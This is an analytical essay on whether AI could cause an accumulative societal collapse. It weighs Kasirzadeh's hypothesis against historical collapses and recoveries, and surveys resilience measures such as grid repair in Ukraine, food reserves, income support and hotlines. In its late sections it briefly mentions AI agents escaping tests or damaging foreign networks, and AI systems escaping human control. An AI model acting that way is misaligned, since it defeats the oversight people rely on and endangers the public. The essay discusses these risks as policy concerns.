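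The United States had a body for answering such questions, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it had no members. The Trump administration had dismissed them in January 2025, during an investigation into Chinese hacking (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Microsoft therefore wrote its own account of its failure, and the FAA, the aviation regulator, investigated the halt to flights alongside the contractor that had installed the router. Rosenzweig (2026) argues in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that people are naturally sceptical of such self-serving explanations, even though they may be accurate. The episode shows how a country without an independent investigator can be left with explanations that people doubt, although neither AI nor social breakdown emptied the board.

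### Crisis as a spur to reform

A frightening event can also improve the response to the next one. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of AI. He doubts these effects would make up for the lost capacity.

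In the repair model, successful reform raises r. If damage is 0.096 and reform raises r from 0.4 to 0.5, capacity settles at 0.74 instead of 0.6, and the collapse level falls from 0.4 to 0.26. This could save the society that had dropped to 0.3, but only if the reform took effect within two periods, because after three its capacity would be slightly below the new collapse level. A crisis is therefore most useful when it frightens people without destroying much, as in 1962, when both governments were still intact.

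The outages of November 2026 were of this kind, and politicians reacted quickly. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 18 November, six days after the first failure, members of both parties in Congress had proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents and safeguards for the government's own AI agents. That day, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for strong security standards for AI agents. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view that the outages were unconnected. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), Mullin suggested that companies warn their customers before installing large patches but said he would not press them to.

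The White House dismissed its national cyber director, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 25 November it announced that it would bring its cyber teams under two national security councils and expand CISA. 72news.ru, summarising an Axios report, also describes an industry alliance, led by JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon, to protect critical infrastructure.

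Much of this had begun before the outages, though they may have sped it up. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* notes that the announcement mixed new plans with measures already under way. Cantwell and Rounds had sent a similar letter in October.

The plan for CISA mainly reverses earlier cuts. The agency had lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025. It has added more than 200 people and expects to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. These roughly 600 hires would replace about three-fifths of the loss. Mullin had said in June that CISA needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. By September, some 250 candidates were still waiting for security clearance. Most of the departures had taken only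 a few months, so CISA has been much slower to replace staff than it was to lose them.

The response also fits the causes poorly. A botched router installation stopped the flights and a software defect disabled Microsoft's email. Extra specialists in fighting hackers would probably have prevented neither. The White House highlighted a rule that gives federal agencies three days to fix certain dangerous flaws. That should stop some attacks, but it leaves agencies less time to test the fixes.

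In air traffic control, the proposed remedy fits the problem more closely, but the obstacle is distrust over how the money is spent. The administration wants $50 billion to modernise American aviation systems. At a hearing on 1 December, lawmakers from both parties asked for an itemised account and pointed out that the FAA had not yet spent billions of an earlier $12.5 billion, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Bedford, who heads the agency, replied that many of the payments were not yet due and that $10 billion of the new money was more urgent. He said the system had been broken for 25 years. Flights across the country had also stopped in 2023, after contract workers deleted critical files, but that did not get the system fixed.

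Modernisation and delay are both risky. The router that stopped the flights in November was part of the modernisation. In testimony prepared for the Senate, Duffy warned that the age of the equipment made further failures in the near term "very possible" (Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026)). He had a reason to emphasise the danger because he was asking for money, but few people at either hearing could have doubted that the equipment was old.

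## Whether separate breakdowns can add up to a global catastrophe

Breakdowns have usually struck one country or region while the rest of the world kept working and could send help. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a much wider breakdown, in which many smaller failures weaken societies over years until one more shock causes them to collapse together.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that pursues its goal at humanity's expense. Accumulative risk comes from less severe disruptions, such as cyberattacks, job losses and disinformation. These gradually reduce resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which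 emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

The accumulative route has four stages, which Kasirzadeh takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. An invented example from banking shows how they could work:

1. Perturbation: a faulty update makes a widely used AI model underestimate how many small firms will repay their loans.
2. Spread: every bank that uses the model refuses credit to the same firms.
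3. Amplification: some of these firms miss payments, and the model uses the missed payments as evidence for cutting credit further.
4. Abrupt transition: once enough firms have failed, banks fail too, and lending stops almost everywhere within days.

People could interrupt this at any stage. A bank might notice that it was turning away good customers, and a central bank could lend to sound banks during the panic. Kasirzadeh leaves it to later researchers to work out how much damage a system can take before the abrupt transition. Until someone does, nobody can use the hypothesis to measure how close a real society is to collapse.

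### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

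| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Mass unemployment with few new jobs | Assumed |
| Simultaneous blackouts on three continents | Assumed; blackouts from cyberattacks have so far lasted hours |
| Blackouts disrupt other services | Argued, and well supported by past blackouts |
| Widespread riots | Partly argued; some blackouts have led to looting and others have not |
| Distrust hampers the response | Argued, with some support from studies of COVID-19 |
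| Regional conflicts become larger wars | Mostly assumed |
| The collapse is irreversible | Mostly assumed |

Thought experiments can make assumptions, and this one makes the hypothesis much easier to picture. But its middle steps are the best supported. The attack that sets off the collapse and the permanence that would make the collapse existential both need separate arguments.

In response to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread quickly, but poor evidence that their damage would be permanent. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Yet researchers developed vaccines within a year,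 and the international connections that had helped to spread the virus also helped to spread the vaccines. By 2021, world economic output was above its 2019 level.

### Three collapses and recoveries

History offers a better test of whether societies recover. The table compares three severe cases.

| Case | Loss | Recovery | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former communist Europe, from 1989 | 3 to 10 million excess deaths in about ten years | A few years in central Europe, over two decades in Russia | Loans and advice, with mixed results |
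| Syria, from 2011 | More than 500,000 deaths, and an economy less than half its former size | Barely begun | Food aid and refuge, but also weapons for both sides |
| Germany and Japan, from 1945 | About 10 million deaths, and output per person down by half or more | About ten years | American aid, protection and trade |

IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* attributes ten million excess deaths between 1990 and 2000 to the upheaval that followed communism. *Man-made Disaster* gives a lower range of three to seven million for the ten years after the Soviet collapse, possibly because it covers fewer countries. In Russia, the premature death rate among men rose by 68 percent between 1990 and 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. IZA World of Labor mainly blames acute stress, especially from sudden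 unemployment, and heavy drinking. Most of the victims did not die from violence or hunger.

The deaths had other causes too. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had raised life expectancy in the late 1980s, and *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* notes that the campaign's abrupt end coincided with the political upheaval. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s might have died sooner without the campaign. The campaign also made life expectancy unusually high in 1989, which is partly why it did not return to that level in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus until 2013.

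The economic losses are also uncertain. Official figures for the fall in output range from 13 percent in the Czech Republic to 77 percent in Georgia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2000) argued that the true declines were much smaller, because the Soviet economy was in worse shape than people had thought. Even so, countries that left the same system at about the same time fared very differently. Central European countries had shorter recessions, introduced programmes for the unemployed and spent more on health, and their death rates soon fell again. Tajikistan had a civil war, and the IMF estimates that its output per person fell by more than two-thirds between 1991 and 1996.

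Foreign help did not guarantee a quick recovery. The IMF, the World Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the European Union and the United States all supported Russia's transition in the 1990s. GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, an official American review from 2000, found mixed results.

Outsiders did both more good and more harm in Syria. Neighbouring countries took in more than five million refugees, and aid agencies fed millions of people who stayed. But Russia and Iran fought for President Bashar al-Assad while other countries armed his opponents, which probably prolonged the war. Assad fell in December 2024. The following February, the UN Development Programme estimated that the economy would not regain its pre-war size until about 2080 if growth stayed as weak as it had recently been. It calculated that growing six times as fast would cut the recovery to ten years.

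Germany and Japan suffered greater losses than Syria and recovered much sooner. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Germany's output per person fell by more than half between 1938 and 1946 and was back to its 1938 level by about 1954. Output per person in Japan halved in 1945 alone and passed its wartime peak in about 1956, by his estimates. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that most bombed Japanese cities had regained their former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

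Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen (1993) argued that the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for western Europe, was too small to rebuild Europe by itself and mattered mainly because it encouraged better economic policies. Skilled workers and many factories had survived the war. The fighting had also stopped, and occupation governments kept order while new institutions took over. In these three cases, the speed of recovery seems to have depended more on peace and working institutions than on the size of the loss.

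None of the three losses was permanent, but each country could draw on a functioning world outside it. The evidence is also biased, because a collapse that ended in human extinction would have left nobody to record it.

### When many countries fail at once

Unrelated breakdowns are very unlikely to coincide on a global scale. If each of 110 countries had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, the chance of 20 or more breaking down in that year would be far below one in a trillion. If 20 of them depended on one AI supplier whose failure would bring them all down, and that supplier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000. A worldwide breakdown would therefore realistically need a shared cause, or failures that spread from one country to the next.

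Simultaneous breakdowns would also leave fewer countries able to help. Suppose there are N countries of equal size and k of them fail. If each working country can meet a fraction h of one failed country's needs, outsiders can cover this share of the total:

h × (N − k)/k.

With 110 countries and h at one-tenth, the functioning countries can fully support 10 failed ones. If 20 fail, the rest can cover only 45 percent of the need, and if 55 fail, only 10 percent. A society that needs outside help to recover might therefore recover from a breakdown that struck it alone but not from the same breakdown during a global crisis.

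Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to send them where they are needed. Twenty countries might together have enough spare transformers but fail to deliver any because phones are down, borders are closed or nobody has clear authority.

The Great Depression is one test of whether countries can recover when many are in trouble at once. Inter Press Service reports that output in Western countries fell by about 30 percent on average between 1929 and 1933 and had recovered by the end of the decade. The figure fits the United States but is too high for much of western Europe. Economies recovered without help from a prosperous outside world. But the slump helped Adolf Hitler take power in Germany, and the war that followed did far more damage. A crisis in many countries at once can therefore be dangerous even if the original problem is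 temporary.

Shared technology can spread a failure even faster than trade and finance did in the 1930s. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 spread worldwide within hours, but it left equipment intact, and engineers had restored nearly all the machines within about ten days. A shared software fault could plausibly cause simultaneous failures, but they would last only if the fault also destroyed equipment or people lost the ability to make repairs.

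China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage because few organisations there used the software. This is a problem for the 2040 scenario, in which the American and Chinese blocs run separate technologies, because the separation should make it harder for one flaw or attack to disable both. But separation could also make the blocs less willing to help each other, and a deliberate attack by one on the other would not need a shared flaw.

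### From national breakdown to global catastrophe

Even breakdowns in many countries might not kill or severely harm people worldwide. The most plausible ways they could lead to a global catastrophe are nuclear war, an uncontained pandemic and a worldwide loss of industry.

Nuclear war could turn a regional conflict into a global catastrophe by causing famine. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause more than two billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Researchers dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. A breakdown could cause such a war only if a government chose to attack, lost control of its weapons or mistook a false alarm for an attack.

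The Soviet collapse is somewhat reassuring. It left roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads spread across several new countries, some in political and economic turmoil, yet nobody used one or is known to have stolen one. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia, and the United States had paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. But this is only one case, and the outcome depended on help from a rich and stable rival.

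A breakdown can also let diseases spread. Polio returned to Syria in 2013 after the war disrupted vaccination. Health workers vaccinated more than 20 million children across the region, and the outbreak ended in 2014 with only 36 confirmed cases. If neighbouring countries had broken down too, it could have spread much further. But a global catastrophe would require a disease that was deadly and very contagious. Breakdown makes such a disease harder to contain, but doesn't create one, except perhaps by leaving laboratories unguarded.

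Losing industry worldwide would sharply reduce harvests and make it hard to transport the remaining food. That loss would require lasting damage to power grids, which a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm could cause. No cyberattack has come close to causing such damage.

### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count a catastrophe as existential if it causes extinction, permanently destroys the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation, or permanently ends people's influence over their future. Any one of these outcomes is enough, even if the others are avoided. For example, survivors could rebuild their cities under a regime they could never remove.

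The three outcomes could share causes, so the chances of avoiding each one can't simply be multiplied. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a 5 percent chance of each outcome. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.95³, or about 86 percent. That chance would be 95 percent if they always occurred together, and 85 percent if no two could occur together.

Recovery might fail because people have already used up most of the coal, oil and metal ore that is easy to reach, so survivors would have less of it than the first industrial societies did. But they would inherit books, tools, crops bred over thousands of years and enormous amounts of scrap metal, and they could make charcoal or use water power. Even if 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, which is in the range of estimates for the world's population 3,000 years ago. They would need to feed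 themselves and live close enough together to rebuild, but they would have a very long time to do it.

A slow recovery can look like a permanent loss. Rome probably had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak, shrank to some tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and didn't pass a million again until the twentieth century. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that failure to recover by a particular date is not evidence that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

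An entrenched dictatorship could be such an obstacle. Frightened people may accept a ruler who promises to restore order. Past dictatorships have ended when leaders died, elites split, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. AI surveillance and automated weapons could make some of these endings less likely, and an AI system might carry out a ruler's wishes after his or her death. To rule the whole world indefinitely, the regime would also have to defeat or absorb every rival state. It would need factories, chips and electricity to maintain its machines, so a collapse that destroyed industry would make the regime harder to sustain.

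### What counts as collapse

Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that critics and proponents use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. It proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Under that definition, an accumulative collapse with survivors would not qualify, however long it lasted.

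Definitions of a global catastrophe vary too. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) lists three criteria, any of which may be enough: a disaster that governments and companies together can't control, significant harm on a global scale, and the failure of critical global systems. COVID-19 met the second, although most essential services kept working. Someone could therefore correctly predict a "global catastrophe" while saying very little about whether civilisation would collapse.

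"Accumulative" has more than one meaning. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the word to harm from repeated everyday use, as when a chatbot keeps validating a lonely person's suspicions. They don't claim that such harm is as severe as an existential threat, so evidence of it would do little to support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

Surveys don't settle the matter either. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but not how likely this was to happen through accumulated breakdowns.

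### Adaptation and resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most direct criticism of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the feedback loops in the hypothesis only make things worse, as if people would do nothing while their society declined. History suggests they would resist. Workers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. People now losing work to AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

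Countries also differ in how they adopt technology. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems to absorb some of the shock of job losses, while China's government can control deployment more tightly. Governments can also learn from policies that fail in other countries. Both factors make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, which is consistent with how differently countries fared after leaving communism.

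Jedlička still does not expect a calm future, because people act on what they believe is coming, as in a bank run. Fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls "social singularity". Resistance to AI might slow the build-up of its harms, or become one of the disruptions that weaken a society. The criticism shows that Kasirzadeh's account leaves out important forces, but not whether they would make a catastrophe more or less likely overall.

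Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give another reason to expect adaptation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

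If they are right, the rapid job losses in the 2040 scenario are unlikely, and governments will have time to respond. But slow institutions could also increase the harm from misuse, because attackers can adopt new tools faster than many organisations can replace vulnerable equipment.

Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and criticise people who want to preserve them unchanged. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence, not just making the models themselves safe. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. This advice doesn't depend on whether Kasirzadeh is right about permanent collapse, because a society that can keep its water and power running is also better prepared for an ordinary disaster.

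## Measures that keep services and public order working

Each way AI could contribute to social breakdown needs a different kind of protection. Engineers can stop one failure from spreading, governments can support people who lose their jobs, and rival states can warn each other about accidents.

### Designing services to survive faults

Resilience engineers assume that some parts of a system will fail, so they try to limit how far each failure spreads and how long repairs take.

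| Measure | How it helps | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate office and control networks | An intruder who reads a utility's email can't reach its machinery | Remote work becomes less convenient | Someone reconnects them to save time |
| Manual operation | Staff can run equipment without its software | Training and extra staff | Staff retire or lose practice |
| Spare parts | Repair crews don't have to wait for a factory | Purchase and storage | Stocks run out, or the parts don't fit |
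| Varied suppliers | One flaw or dispute doesn't stop everything | Higher prices and more training | The suppliers share a hidden component |
| Staged software updates | A faulty update reaches few machines before someone notices | Flaws stay open for longer | The fault shows only later or under heavy load |

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to rely on manual operation in March 2019, when criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. It refused to pay. Many plants kept producing with paper instructions, and some retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost roughly $70 million, but the company would have found it harder to cope if nobody had remembered the old methods.

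Staged updates could have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage. If the company had sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the affected machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. But a short trial would not have caught the defect in Microsoft's email servers, because that defect caused no trouble for three months.

Testing patches before installing them also gives attackers more time. Suppose an outage and a break-in would each cost a hospital $1 million. Suppose also that one patch in 1,000 would cause an outage, and that a week of testing would catch half of those. Testing then saves an average of $500 per patch, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw that week is below 1 in 2,000. The chance could plausibly be that low for an obscure flaw, but not for one that criminals are already using.

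### Repairing Ukraine's power grid during the war

Russian attacks have tested Ukraine's grid far more harshly than any known cyberattack could. Between October 2025 and early March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, and repair crews partly restored 3.5 GW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). On average, Russia damaged nearly 2 GW a month while crews restored about 0.7 GW. By early April, crews had restored more than 4 GW in total (Kyrychenko, 2026).

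In mid-January, electricity demand in Ukraine reached 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW. Some areas lost power for 17 hours or more a day. The grid kept working partly because imports covered about a fifth of the electricity the country used that winter, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW. Heating was harder to replace, and several times about 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 apartment buildings had no heat for days.

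Spare parts helped Ukraine, but in January 2026 its energy companies had no power transformers left in reserve, according to the Ostrobothnia Chamber of Commerce's *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). Donated equipment often needed extra engineering before it would fit, but Ukraine could install two large transformers from Lithuania at once because both countries had inherited the same voltage levels from the Soviet grid. *Energy System Resilience*, the International Energy Agency's report on the lessons of the war, gives this example and recommends standard designs. Austria's grid operator, for example, has reduced its range of transformers to four models.

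Standard equipment makes repairs faster, but it can also give many sites the same flaw. Utilities can reduce this tradeoff by buying interchangeable transformers and using control software from several suppliers.

Ukraine's small generators survived Russian attacks much better than its large power plants. The IEA reports that Russia damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralised generating capacity but only 7 percent of its distributed capacity, meaning many small sources such as rooftop solar panels. The comparison is partly misleading because Russia targeted the large plants. Still, an attacker might disable a 300-megawatt plant with a few missiles, but would need to hit 60 separate 5-megawatt sites to remove the same capacity. However, each connected battery or solar panel gives hackers another possible way in.

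Batteries can cover short gaps in the power supply. The energy company DTEK and its partner Fluence spent €125 million on batteries at six sites. The batteries can supply 600,000 homes for two hours, which is enough for an evening peak but not for a day-long blackout.

Ukraine has protected its power system better from cyberattacks than from missiles. In April 2022, defenders stopped a cyberattack on substations that could have cut off power to about 2 million people. The IEA credits separated networks, constant monitoring and rapid information sharing with other countries. But it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and Russia may have put less effort into hacking because missiles did more damage.

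Ukraine's fuel came from many countries, so threats from Hungary and Slovakia to stop deliveries mattered little. Its electricity supply was more vulnerable because Hungary provided nearly half of its imports in February, or roughly a tenth of all the electricity Ukraine used. Hungary threatened to cut off this supply during a dispute over Russian oil, but never did.

Repairs are also expensive and may not last. Ukraine's regional plans to protect power, heat and water would cost about €5 billion and were only 47 percent complete in September, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026). In November, DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households, a monthly record (UA.News, *DTEK Set a Record*). This figure must count many households more than once, since it includes nearly 4 million in the Odesa region, which has fewer than 3 million people. Crews had repaired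 some sites dozens of times. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also attacks the repair crews, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group forecasts a peak power shortage of 2.57 GW this winter if the weather is moderate and there are no large new losses. If attacks intensify, it expects a shortage of up to 5.67 GW, with too little power in 68 percent of hours instead of 8 percent (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*). Good repair work has kept the country running, but it can't do so indefinitely if attacks destroy equipment faster than crews can fix it.

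A cyberattack would probably leave more equipment intact than the physical attacks on Ukraine's grid did, but if it also disabled neighbouring grids, it would cut off the kind of electricity imports that helped keep Ukraine running.

### Food and water at home

Household supplies give the authorities time to organise help. If 70 percent of a city's million residents can feed themselves for a week, relief workers need to feed 300,000 people that week instead of a million.

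Sweden asks households to be ready to manage without state help for at least a week, and wants the country as a whole to withstand serious disruption for three months. Finland advises households to keep three days of supplies, and its government holds at least six months' worth of grain. Household supplies help at once, while the grain protects against a failed harvest or a long interruption to trade. Grain is of little use in a blackout unless mills, bakeries and lorries still work.

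Sweden advises people to store at least three litres of water per adult per day, so four adults need 84 litres for a week. That much water is hard to store in a small flat, and some families can't afford a week's extra food. Public reserves therefore have to cover people who have none of their own. Governments should also spread these reserves across many sites. Ukraine lost much of its fuel early in the war when Russia hit a few large storage sites.

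Preparedness advice can alarm people if it comes as a sudden warning. In January 2024, Sweden's civil defence minister said there could be war in Sweden, and the head of the armed forces urged people to prepare mentally. A children's helpline reported many more calls about war, and shops sold more emergency radios and water containers.

Warnings appear to work better when they tell people what they can do about the danger. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found this when they combined the results of 127 papers on messages that use fear. They also found that such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. Most of the messages were about health, so this is only indirect evidence about war or blackouts. It still supports giving regular, practical advice before a crisis, which also lets people stock up gradually.

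### Income support and retraining

Income support keeps job loss from leading to crime by giving people money while they look for work. Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio (2022) matched Brazilian employment records to criminal cases and found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23 percent more likely to commit a crime. They also compared workers who barely qualified for unemployment benefits with workers who narrowly missed out. The benefits completely offset the increase in crime, but only until the payments ended.

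This is strong evidence for income support, but it also shows a problem with temporary payments. If AI eliminated jobs permanently, a few months of benefits might only postpone the crime. Longer support would be expensive. Paying $20,000 a year to a tenth of the American workforce would cost about $340 billion annually, roughly 1 percent of national income, and tax revenue from work might be falling at the same time.

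Retraining costs less if it leads to lasting jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train low-income workers for industries with vacancies. Participants earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after training. But the programmes chose participants carefully, and jobs were waiting for them.

Those conditions might not hold during mass job loss. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested job-search help for young French graduates by varying how many people received it in each area. Some of the participants' gains came at the expense of other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI reduced the total number of jobs, retraining could mostly change who was unemployed. It could also prepare people for work that AI would soon take over.

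### Cash and therapy in Liberia

A small number of people commit a large share of violent crime, so a programme for them may do more to prevent it than support for everyone. Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017), in *Reducing Crime and Violence*, tested such a programme in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, with 999 men who were involved in crime and violence and were 25 on average. One lottery offered half of them eight weeks of group therapy, and a second gave half of all the men $200, about three months' earnings, so some were assigned both and some neither.

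The sessions used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice harmful habits of thought and practise different responses. Most of the group leaders had themselves been fighters or criminals. They taught the men to control anger, plan ahead and see themselves as ordinary members of society.

Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues interviewed 833 of the men a decade later for *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023). The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's score for crime and aggression differed from that of the men who received neither. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.

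| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Only therapy and cash together had a statistically clear effect at every stage. The ten-year result for therapy alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Cash alone had no clear effect at any stage in this analysis, although the 2017 paper described an initial benefit. The men mostly spent the money on small businesses, many of which failed within a year because of theft, illness or confiscation by the authorities.

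After ten years, the comparison group reported an average of 1.8 thefts and robberies per man every two weeks, and men who had received both therapy and cash reported 0.9 fewer. Therapy and cash cost $530 per man. If the effect was similar in the years between surveys, each treated man committed on average at least 200 fewer of these crimes over the decade, at a cost of about $2.65 per crime avoided. About a tenth of the men had died by the end of the decade, and the treatment did not clearly reduce deaths.

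All these results rely on the men's own reports. To check their answers, researchers spent several days with some of them after the one-year survey and found no sign that treated men hid more than untreated men. They did not repeat the check after ten years.

The results apply poorly to mass job loss. Nearly all the benefit was among the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start, and few people laid off from office jobs have a similar history. The programme also treated less than 1 percent of the men in each neighbourhood, so it didn't test what would happen if millions needed help. The weak effect of cash alone isn't evidence against unemployment benefits, because a single grant is very different from regular payments.

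Similar therapy could still help the few people whom job loss pushed towards violence, if someone could identify them. Results in richer countries are less clear. In Chicago, the READI programme offered therapy and 18 months of paid work to men at high risk of gun violence. It did not clearly reduce the researchers' main measure of serious violence, though arrests for shootings and killings fell.

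### Policing and public consent

Police can prevent crime by patrolling the places where it is most common, but heavy policing can make residents less willing to report crimes or give evidence. In three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) tested whether training could help. They gave some officers 40 hours of instruction in listening to people, explaining decisions and treating everyone with respect, then sent trained and untrained officers to different high-crime streets.

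The trained officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than on the other streets. Residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but their view of police legitimacy did not clearly improve. The training is fairly cheap, though it won't help much if a city has too few officers to send.

Surveillance involves a sharper conflict between order and consent. A review of 40 years of research by Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) found that security cameras reduced crime by about 13 percent. They worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violence. Cameras in a car park probably don't reduce anyone's trust in the state, but if police used AI to identify everyone at a protest, peaceful critics might trust it less and stay away. Requiring police to get a judge's approval to search for a named suspect would protect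 most of these critics, but could slow the police when an attack was close.

### Limits on access to public offices

Courts and agencies can protect themselves from large numbers of AI-written submissions by charging fees or limiting how many each person may file. In 2013 Britain began charging workers up to £1,200 to take a claim to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, which suggests that the fees did not mainly deter weak claims. The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 because they blocked access to justice.

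Offices would do less harm if they gave each person a free allowance, such as three submissions a year, and charged only for more. They would have to check identities to enforce the limit, which creates another barrier. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a fingerprint requirement for food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The requirement did not reduce fraud by itself, but it caused the 23 percent of households without a registered ID to receive about 10 percent less food. Offices can avoid some of this harm by accepting several kinds of proof and letting people apply in person.

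AI-assisted processing could keep an office open to everyone, but errors can be disastrous. The Dutch tax authority used software to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Harsh laws also contributed to the harm by making parents repay the full benefit over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

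It would be safer to let AI approve clear cases and leave refusals to people. If an office received a million claims and AI could safely approve 800,000, staff would have five times as long for each of the remaining 200,000. Some fraudulent claims would get through, so the office would still need to check a random sample of approvals.

### Hotlines and accident warnings

Governments can use hotlines to explain an event before a rival mistakes it for an attack. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship. The United States used its direct line to Moscow to explain that the aircraft it was sending were only going to help the ship. The line cost very little, though nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have reacted dangerously without the explanation.

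A hotline between governments doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments can also lie over a hotline, and even honest communication doesn't remove the motive for a preventive war.

Notification agreements require a government to warn others about an accident. The Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, and within five months countries had adopted a convention requiring early warning of such accidents. A similar agreement could cover AI agents that escape a test or damage another country's networks. Governments might hesitate to report these incidents because doing so could reveal a secret project or a flaw that others could exploit.

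### Resilience compared with limits on AI

Limits on AI development or release act at an earlier stage than any of these measures. If a developer doesn't release a model that can find flaws in thousands of industrial controllers, criminals can't use that model against hospitals and water companies. Limits are also the more relevant protection against a system that escapes human control, which stocks of spare transformers and food would do little to stop.

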